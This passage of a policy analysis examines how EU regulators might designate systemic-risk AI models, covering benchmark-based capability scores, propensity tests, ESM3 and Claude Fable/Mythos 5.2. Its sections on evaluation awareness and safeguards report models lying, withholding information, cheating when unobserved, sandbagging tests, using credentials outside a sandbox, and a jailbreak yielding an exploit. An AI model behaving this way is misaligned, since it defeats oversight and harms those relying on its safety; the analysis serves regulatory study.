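Regulators can test a model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave, which user numbers don't show. Two more studies from the Joint Research Centre's October 2025 collection deal with such tests. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers a way to measure whether a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes also testing for propensity, a model's tendency to behave harmfully rather than its ability to do so. Like the study of reach, both are advice from outside experts, not Commission policy.

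### Turning benchmark scores into one number

The AI Act sets no method for comparing a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would run each model on a basket of public benchmarks that cover different general skills and cost little to run, with $1,000 as a rough limit. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
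- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, simple programming tasks
- parts of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which test models as agents on software and machine-learning work

The researchers combine the scores using principal components analysis. On a chart with one axis per benchmark and one point per model, the points form a long, narrow cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The first principal component is the line along the cloud's longest direction, and the researchers use a model's position on that line as a measure of its general capability.

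This example shows the arithmetic with four invented models and two invented benchmarks. The knowledge test has an average score of 60 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, of 10. The coding test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation puts both tests on the same scale.

| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Standardised scores | Position on the first component |
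|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46 | 30 | −1.4 and −1.0 | −1.70 |
| Q | 58 | 30 | −0.2 and −1.0 | −0.85 |
| R | 62 | 70 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.85 |
| S | 74 | 70 | 1.4 and 1.0 | 1.70 |

With two benchmarks that rise together, the first component always gives both standardised scores the same weight, about 0.71. Model P's position is therefore 0.71 × (−1.4 − 1.0), or −1.70. In this example the component accounts for 90% of the variation between the models.

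Suppose the regulator chooses R as the reference model, which sets the threshold at 0.85. A new model, T, scores 70 on knowledge and 60 on coding. Its standardised scores are 1.0 and 0.5, and its position is 1.06, so it has high-impact capabilities. Another new model, U, scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on coding, which gives it a position of 0.35, below the threshold. Both models' raw scores average 65, but T has the higher position because models differ less on the knowledge test, so each point there counts for more.

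Hobbhahn and colleagues did the same with 33 real models and the first four benchmarks in their basket, scored from 0 to 1.

In the resulting formula, GPQA-diamond has the largest weight (3.27), followed by MMLU-Pro (2.60), MATH-level-5 (2.30) and HumanEval (1.98). To find a model's overall score, the researchers multiply each benchmark result by its weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

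They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, purely for illustration. It scored 0.99, and eight other models scored higher. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

### How far to trust the capability score

The ranking changed little when the researchers varied the inputs. Dropping one benchmark reordered at most about 23 of the 528 pairs of models. But a regulator cares most about models near the threshold, where small differences decide the outcome. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o.

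DeepSeek-R1's ranking, third from the bottom, was plainly wrong because the model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The researchers knew about the fault and presented the table only as a proof of concept, but a developer could produce a similar failure on purpose to stay out of the class. The researchers propose that if the regulator gets a much better score by the same procedure, the regulator's result should prevail. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage cheating, since customers would take a low score as a sign that the model is weak.

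The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The researchers would treat a benchmark as saturated once the three best models come within 1 percentage point of its ceiling, and would review the basket every six months. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models and that MMLU-Pro soon wouldn't. In their February 2025 data, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. Models have improved so much since then that all three benchmarks are probably of little use for ranking today's leaders. Perfect marks on all four benchmarks would give a score of 4.90, so the 2025 formula can still show that a model beats GPT-4o, but it leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

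### The two tiers

A general capability score cannot show whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, or how readily it would use that skill. Vanschoren argues that a model below the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk. He would therefore add safety benchmarks, which typically give a model harmful requests or tempting situations and record how often it responds badly. AI Luminate, for example, covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Many models fail it more than 10% of the time.

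Running every safety benchmark on every model would be expensive, so Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. Tier 1 covers all general-purpose models and consists of cheap capability tests and short tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated conversations with users. A model that scores below the capability threshold and shows no red flags is generally exempt from further testing. Tier 2 covers models above the threshold and consists of targeted tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

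Models meant for high-risk domains, such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure, go to Tier 2 regardless of capability. This exception would cover a model that helps run a power grid but has only a few dozen users, which a user count would miss. But it also makes testing depend on intended use, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know where its customers will deploy it.

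The proposal is unclear about weak models that raise a red flag. Presumably they would go on to Tier 2, since Tier 1 does not exempt them, but the description of Tier 2 does not mention them. The tiers also determine only which models are tested. Vanschoren does not say what failure rate should lead to designation.

### Both triggers or either one

Vanschoren calls his proposal a "dual-trigger" framework, but it is unclear whether a model must meet both conditions. His final recommendation would classify models "based on a combination of" high-impact capabilities and demonstrated harmful propensities, which suggests that both are required. Elsewhere he describes safety benchmarks as a filter that finds dangerous models "regardless of their general intelligence", which suggests that propensity alone is enough.

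| Type of model | If both triggers are necessary | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable, harmful tendencies found | In the class | In the class |
| Highly capable, no harmful tendencies found | Outside | In the class |
| Less capable, harmful tendencies found | Outside | In the class |
| Less capable, no harmful tendencies found | Outside | Outside |

Requiring both high capability and harmful tendencies would conflict with the AI Act as it stands, because high-impact capabilities alone are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. It would also leave out the less capable but dangerous models that Vanschoren wants to include. And once a very capable model had left the class by passing the safety benchmarks, its developer could let its safety decline, as could the developer of a model excluded for its guardrails.

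If either trigger is enough, safety benchmarks can only add models to the class. That fits Vanschoren's purpose better, and the Commission could probably adopt this rule under existing law, since benchmarks are among the criteria it may use to designate a model. The drawback is a larger class. Vanschoren warns that an overly broad class could burden small developers, and a cut-off at a 10% failure rate on AI Luminate would bring in many models.

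### From a failure rate to the probability of harm

Compute, general capability and reach give almost no information about how a model tends to behave. Vanschoren proposes safety benchmarks meant to reveal, among other things, a model's "likelihood to generate dangerous content". His proposal comes closer than any other to including likelihood in the criteria for designating AI models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding measures of propensity to measures of capability improved predictions of how AI systems perform on tasks.

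However, some of the benchmarks Vanschoren lists don't measure propensity. For loss of control, he cites a capability metric, the research group METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. A regulator who used it as the second trigger would be measuring impact again instead of likelihood.

Even a true measure of propensity gives only the chance of a harmful response under the conditions of the test. The chance of harm in the world also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, who has access to it, and what other safeguards stand in the way. Suppose model D complies with 2% of harmful requests in a test and model E with 20%. D is open to the public and receives 100,000 such requests a year, while E is open only to vetted customers and receives 500. In both cases a separate filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers:

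- Model D: 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 200 harmful answers a year
- Model E: 500 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 10 harmful answers a year

D has a tenth of E's propensity but gives 20 times as many harmful answers. Most of those answers may not lead to an attack, because the person who gets one must still carry it out. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt at D had an independent 2% chance of success before filtering, someone who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

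Tests of how a model behaves on its own initiative have a similar limitation. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models tools and lets them choose between safe and harmful ways to finish a task. It adds pressure to take shortcuts, because well-trained models were expected to choose the harmful way only rarely in neutral conditions. The result is a rate of harmful choices under that pressure. To turn it into a yearly probability, a regulator would need to know how often real users put models under similar pressure.

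### How stable the results are

Many safety benchmarks use a second AI model as a judge to decide whether each response is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The same judge applied each version to six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on which version the judge used. If a regulator had set the cut-off at 20%, nine versions would have put the model above it and three below.

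The clearest differences between models persisted whichever wording the judge used. DeepSeek V3 was almost always the worst of the six, while models in the middle often changed places. Changing the wording moved the harmful rate by 39.6 percentage points for copyright but by only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, which are closer to what the AI Act means by systemic risk. The 4.3-point change is still large relative to that category's average rate of 5.5%. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the experiment does not show which version is right.

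Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four AI judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Even changes to text formatting could affect their verdicts. However, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that judges running the same instructions five times agreed with themselves at least 95.54% of the time. A regulator could therefore get repeatable results by always using the same judge and instructions, though those results may still be wrong.

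The tested model's answers vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. On average, 24.9% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. Flips in both directions may partly cancel out in a benchmark's overall rate, but they matter more for an estimate of misuse, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

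### When a model recognises the test

A test is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model can recognise the test and behaves differently during it. In 2025 experiments on OpenAI models, researchers found that recognising a test made the models' behaviour look better. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models took more covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, when researchers removed signs of test recognition from their written reasoning, and fewer when researchers added such signs.

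A small experiment in November 2026 had a similar result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

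Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in approximately matched real cases from its coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in the task.

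Anthropic got an even sharper contrast by training a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this version refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to misbehave by telling it that it would be graded.

A regulator can't correct for models behaving differently when they detect a test by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the error can go either way. Measuring how well each model detects tests would not solve the problem either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that their ability to detect a test, the effect on their behaviour and the ease of changing it were only weakly related. In one experiment on 35 of them, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%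 when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real.

The tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better results on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank them even though its rates were wrong. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test recognition. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so part of its improvement was real. But a ranking is not enough for a designation threshold, which requires an accurate rate.

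Newer models make the problem harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI observed more signs of this suspicion in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to company documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no signs of it to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

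### What a propensity test would reward

A developer that deliberately does badly on a capability test harms its reputation. A test for harmful tendencies lacks this deterrent, because the score that avoids designation also pleases customers. Some of the effort to improve that score would make models safer, which is an advantage over a compute threshold, but the rest might only improve their behaviour in tests.

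It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has lost a harmful tendency or has become better at recognizing tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut the rate of covert actions in its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but that better test recognition may have confounded the result. The Decoder reports that later training aimed only at performance undid some of the improvement, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

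Hidden test questions would stop developers from training on the answers, but would not stop a model from recognising that it is in a test or from underperforming. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's warning that models could lower their results on dangerous-capability tests, either on a person's instructions or on their own. That would also undermine the capability trigger.

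A propensity trigger could also discourage developers from looking for problems. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, and has disclosed that these agents caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. If such findings counted towards designation, a company that searched less thoroughly would look safer.

These incentives would be weaker if a good test result could never remove a capable model from the class. A regulator could still use a bad result to add a model below the capability threshold, much as Irish supervisors could raise a firm's impact category but not lower it. Tests sometimes exaggerate misbehaviour, so the developer of such a model should be able to contest the result with records of real use if the model is already on the market.

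## ESM3, a small biology model proposed for designation

A compute threshold can miss a specialised model that learned something dangerous from relatively little computing power. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this has happened with ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They propose designating it as a systemic-risk model under the AI Act, although its largest version used only about a tenth of the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption of systemic risk. They also conclude that the Act doesn't cover ESM3 under the European Commission's current interpretation.

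### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does in the body. ESM3 learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins by predicting hidden parts of their sequences, shapes and functions. A scientist can give the model part of a protein, or keywords describing what the protein should do, and it proposes the rest. The company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024, and the research organisation Biohub now distributes it. Biohub's *ESM3* suggests uses in medicine, research and clean energy.

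In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained ESM3 in three sizes and tested each on a set of difficult design tasks. To demonstrate the model, they had it design a glowing protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. They estimate that natural evolution would take over 500 million years to produce that much change.

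| Version | Parameters | Training compute | Difficult tasks solved after tuning | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | Up to 2.7 × 10^21 | 18.8% | Anyone can download an open version |
| Medium | 7 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 37.4% | Through a hosted service |
| Large | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 65.5% | Through a hosted service |

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version because it is the easiest to misuse, but they mistakenly attribute the large version's compute to it. That puts it at ten times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose. By the developer's figures, its compute is about 1/37 of that level and 1/3,700 of the systemic-risk threshold.

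The mistake weakens their legal argument but supports their wider point that compute is a poor guide to what a specialised model can do. The glowing protein came from the medium version, which also used fewer than 10^23 operations. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* makes the same point about biology in general, noting that a fairly lightweight model trained on detailed data can design new viruses that infect bacteria.

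### Whether a protein model is general-purpose

The systemic-risk class contains only general-purpose models, so a case for designating ESM3 must first show that it is one. Article 3(63) of the Act requires "significant generality", competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and the ability to be integrated into many downstream systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, because other software can use its predictions to screen mutations or rank candidate proteins.

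Recital 98 gives the best support for the other two. It states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as having significant generality. ESM3 learned by self-supervision, predicting hidden parts of its data, and even its open version has 1.4 billion parameters. But Recital 99 mentions only text, audio, images and video as examples of what such models produce.

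The Commission's guidelines are harder to satisfy. Their usual criterion is 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather or "physical systems", and Qureshi and colleagues think that description closely matches ESM3.

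Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways around this. The Commission could treat protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. It could also use paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which covers models that fail the usual criterion but "exceptionally" show significant generality.

Counting protein sequences as a language reads the guidelines too broadly. People can discuss almost any subject in a human language, whereas a protein sequence describes only a protein. ESM3 accepts function keywords from a fixed vocabulary of about 68,000, but users cannot converse with it.

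Paragraph 20 is more promising. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, ESM3 can predict a protein's shape, identify its function or design a new one. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 in the same "general-purpose" category as leading language models, but that category is based on models' uses within biology. If performing several tasks within one field were enough for the Act, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms might qualify too, yet the guidelines exclude weather models.

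The Act doesn't specify how different the tasks must be, so the Commission could adopt the broader reading. Qureshi and colleagues consider designating ESM3 on that basis the easiest short-term remedy, preferably with a revision of the guidelines. Without the revision, the Commission would be departing from its own guidance, as FSOC did when it designated MetLife. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose, or using other laws, such as export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.

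### The Annex XIII criteria

If ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the Commission could use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate it even though it is below the compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues base their case for designation mainly on the model's biological inputs and outputs and its advanced capability. Applying all the criteria gives a more mixed result.

| Criterion | ESM3 |
|---|---|
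| Parameters | 98 billion in the large version, 1.4 billion in the open one |
| Training data | 771 billion tokens drawn from billions of proteins |
| Training compute | About a tenth of the threshold for the large version, far less for the open one |
| Types of input and output | Biological sequences, which the Annex names as an example |
| Benchmarks, autonomy and tools | Advanced at protein design in 2024, but not an autonomous agent |
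| Business users and end users | Unknown |

The Annex sets no minimum number of criteria, so falling short on compute doesn't rule out designation. The researchers treat the Annex's mention of biological sequences as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. That reading is reasonable, but a harmless protein model would also meet the criterion.

The case for designating ESM3 therefore has to rest mostly on evidence of advanced capability, and that evidence is becoming outdated. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* describes a newer model in the same family, trained with 2.4 × 10^23 operations, as the basis for state-of-the-art protein prediction and design, so ESM3 may no longer lead even its own field.

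ESM3's reach adds little support for designation. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* shows 2,406 downloads in a month. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, but nothing suggests that ESM3 has the 10,000 registered business users needed for the Act's presumption.

### Evidence of impact

Qureshi and colleagues use a "biorisk chain" to show systemic risk, dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They base these judgements on the model's documentation and call them subjective. They did not test whether anyone performed better with ESM3.

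The chain is mainly evidence about likelihood, because making a step easier raises the chance that an attack succeeds but doesn't show how many people it would harm. For severity, the researchers rely on the general danger of biological weapons, which is recognised in Recital 110 and the Act's Code of Practice.

Hopkins addresses impact more directly, arguing that chatbots might allow more people to attempt an attack, whereas biological models could make one far more devastating, for example by helping someone design a more transmissible disease. But that example concerns what such models could do in the future. Neither Hopkins nor Qureshi and colleagues estimate how much worse ESM3 itself could make an attack.

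### Evidence of likelihood

A model that makes several steps in the chain more likely to succeed can double the overall chance of success, but that chance stays very small if another step is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose that each of the seven steps has an independent 50% chance of success, so that an attempt succeeds about once in 128 tries. If a model raised the chance to 60% for four of the steps, an attempt would succeed about once in 62 tries. But if one of the other three steps had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from about 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 31,000.

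The remaining steps therefore matter a great deal, and they include practical obstacles that software doesn't remove. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that acquiring materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection remain significant barriers. They describe the open version as accessible to people with little technical skill, but elsewhere they assume a user who has enough biological expertise or gets the missing knowledge from a chatbot whose safeguards have failed. The research organisation RAND has designed tests of whether AI agents can operate ESM3 for a user. If agents can, a malicious user would need less skill to run the model but would still need a laboratory.

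They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who disagree with them and argued in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the chance of real attacks, and that good models for assessing the danger are scarce.

The way the developer released ESM3 both raises and lowers the likelihood of harm. Anyone can download the open version, now under a permissive licence, and run it where nobody can monitor them. The two larger versions are available only through a hosted service with safety filtering. Qureshi and colleagues argue that all three have the same core functions, but the large version solved more than three times as many difficult tasks as the small one. Their case therefore relies on how easy the weakest version is to access and how much compute the strongest version used.

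They also don't weigh what the developer left out of the open version. Hayes and colleagues removed 10.6 million sequences from its training sets, covering viruses and organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins, and deleted 14% of the function keywords. They then compared the model's predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. The correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins but barely changed for other proteins, from 0.46 to 0.45. An older method that doesn't use deep learning did better on the viral proteins.

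Outside experts who reviewed the open version agreed unanimously that its benefits greatly outweighed its potential risks. However, the developer arranged that review, and the filtering may not last. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in such models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. The paper discusses Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, so it gives a reason to test ESM3 but does not show whether ESM3 has the same weakness.

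Article 51 doesn't require an estimate of likelihood, but most of the paper's evidence concerns whether ESM3 makes an attack easier. The case for designation holds only if biological weapons are severe enough for any meaningful help to count. ESM3 must also give such help, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Objections to designating it

Even if "general-purpose" were read broadly enough to cover ESM3, the model would still have to be compared with the most advanced general-purpose models. It can't write an essay or a computer program, and it would fail almost any test of general ability, including the basket of benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced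 general-purpose models.

The Commission could answer that Article 51 also covers a model with an "equivalent" impact, so ESM3 needn't match a chatbot at everything if its misuse could do as much harm. That is probably the best legal argument for designation, but it requires evidence of impact, which the paper lacks.

Designation would also set a precedent for academic developers. Qureshi and colleagues think the same gap may apply to other protein models, including AlphaFold, RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2, some of which came from university groups. If broad usefulness within biology and strong results were enough for designation, a small laboratory could face duties written for the largest AI companies. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest rules, and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. But a laboratory that publishes a model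 for companies to use might not be exempt.

Such a laboratory would also have no standard test to follow. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, even providers already in the class use different methods, baselines and reporting formats to evaluate biological risks.

Designation would also come late, because the open version has been available since 2024 and new duties for Biohub wouldn't remove the copies people already have. It would mainly help with the hosted versions and future releases.

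As of early December 2026, neither Biohub nor the Commission was known to have replied publicly to the paper. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied biological models more broadly, and its *Biological AI models* (2026) identifies policy considerations for the EU from a dataset of 480 such models.

### What the three designs would decide

Under an impact-only test, whether ESM3 is designated depends on the indicator. Compute and general capability would exclude every version. A regulator that measured the worst biological harm a model could help cause might include the large version. The open version would be harder to decide because some data was left out of its training. Removing data reduces what a model can do, while a refusal or usage filter only makes harm less likely, so an impact-only test should take the missing data into account unless users can easily restore the knowledge.

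A joint test would require knowing how much ESM3 raises the yearly chance of an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose an attack would cause 100 billion euros of harm. If ESM3 raised its yearly chance by 1 in 10,000, the added expected loss would be 10 million euros a year, enough for designation under a 5 million euro cut-off. If it raised the chance by 1 in 10 million, the added loss would be only 10,000 euros a year. The paper's judgements about seven steps can't be used to distinguish these cases, so a regulator that required proof of likelihood would not designate ESM3.

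A two-stage design would cover the same versions as the impact-only test, then use likelihood to set the developer's duties. Biohub might have to check who uses the large version and, before publishing another open model, test whether filtered knowledge can be recovered. The AI Act already has two stages, but neither applies to ESM3 under the current guidelines because it doesn't count as a general-purpose model. Amending the Act to drop that condition would make ESM3 eligible, but the Commission would still need a way to measure biological impact, which Annex XIII doesn't provide.

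## Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "the same underlying model". That model is far more capable than ESM3, and its two versions differ only in what they allow users to do, whereas ESM3's three versions differ in capability. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that want it for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply. A regulator who took safeguards into account could designate one version and not the other.

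### What each version allows

Fable relies on classifiers, small AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, such as those for writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research. According to Help Net Security, an older model answers the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

In *Same model, different safeguards*, Nachez describes the safeguards on the June versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from its weights. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored like Mythos 5 except on tasks that triggered the classifiers, where it scored like Opus 4.8. A regulator who ran a hacking benchmark through Fable's public interface would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8. To measure the underlying model's capabilities, the regulator would have to test it with the safeguards off.

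Anthropic also tested how many of 1,829 already published software flaws its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. Attackers could break into software with the same skill that defenders use to repair it.

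| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying capability | Same | Same |
| Access | Anyone | Approved organisations, plus enterprise customers through a code-scanning product |
| Cyber and biology safeguards | Strong | Looser |
| Probable reach | Very wide | Much narrower |
| Main route to misuse | Getting past the classifiers | A dishonest employee or a stolen account |

A test for harmful tendencies would not distinguish the versions either. Anthropic expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to behave similarly well because they shared an underlying model. In November the company tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1.

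### Which version is more likely to cause harm

Fable has more users than Mythos but blocks a larger share of dangerous requests. Suppose criminals send Fable 10,000 such requests a year and its safeguards stop 99%, so 100 get through. Suppose Mythos receives only 200, from rogue employees and stolen accounts, but stops none of them. Mythos would give twice as many harmful answers as Fable. If Fable's safeguards stopped only 97%, 300 would get through and Fable would be the more dangerous version.

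The ranking depends on a difference of two percentage points in the block rate, which is hard to measure because attackers keep looking for new ways around the classifiers. It also depends on how well Anthropic vets and monitors Mythos users.

Such an estimate can change quickly, as it did for Fable 5. As Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that bypasses the model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government responded in June with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later. Anthropic then released Fable 5 with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

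The export controls were not a designation, but they show how a model's legal position can change when it depends on its safeguards. The government lifted the controls within three weeks of imposing them, after a change to the classifier rather than to the model's capabilities. It had imposed them on both versions, even though the jailbreak concerned only Fable, but it restored access separately, letting selected operators and defenders of American critical infrastructure return to Mythos first.

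Anthropic has kept adjusting the safeguards since. The July classifier blocked more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is plausible if most of the blocked requests were harmless. But weaker safeguards would also block fewer requests, so outsiders can't tell from the drop alone whether the safeguards are still as robust.

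### What the three designs would decide

An impact-only test would treat Fable and Mythos as one model and designate it if its capabilities passed the cut-off. Anthropic warned in June that someone could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, which supports a high estimate of impact. The AI Act would probably also treat them as one model, because it classifies models rather than products built on them, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal.

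If the test measured reach instead of capability, the regulator would have to decide whether to count Fable's and Mythos's users together. Counting them separately could leave Mythos below a threshold that Fable passed, even though Mythos gives its users more dangerous help.

Under a joint test, the regulator has a reason to assess the versions separately, because their likelihoods of misuse differ. In the example above, suppose each dangerous request that gets through adds 80,000 euros of expected harm. Fable's expected loss is then 8 million euros a year and Mythos's is 16 million. With a cut-off of 20 million euros, a regulator would designate neither version if it assessed them separately, but would designate the model if it added their losses together, because the total is 24 million. If versions are assessed separately, a provider could avoid designation by dividing one model into several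 versions, each below the cut-off.

A two-stage design would designate the underlying model as systemically risky and then set duties for each version. For Fable, the regulator might require regular attempts to break the classifiers. For Mythos, it might require checks on applicants and protection against stolen accounts. Anthropic would need to guard the weights equally well for both versions, because a thief who copied them would get the model without the classifiers.

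### When a capability becomes dangerous enough

A regulator that leaves safeguards out of the test must still decide how much capability is too much. Anthropic makes a similar decision under its own safety policy, which sets capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions. The CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2.

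Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus task, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

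Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and the company judges whether the improvement is enough to reach CB-2. He doubts this method would catch a sudden jump in advance, for instance if someone found a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back.

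That is a good reason to fix a cut-off before testing, as the Basel Committee does for banks. A regulator could put a model in the class if any report scores at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. The number would be somewhat arbitrary and would miss a jump after the test, but it would at least keep the standard from rising with each model.

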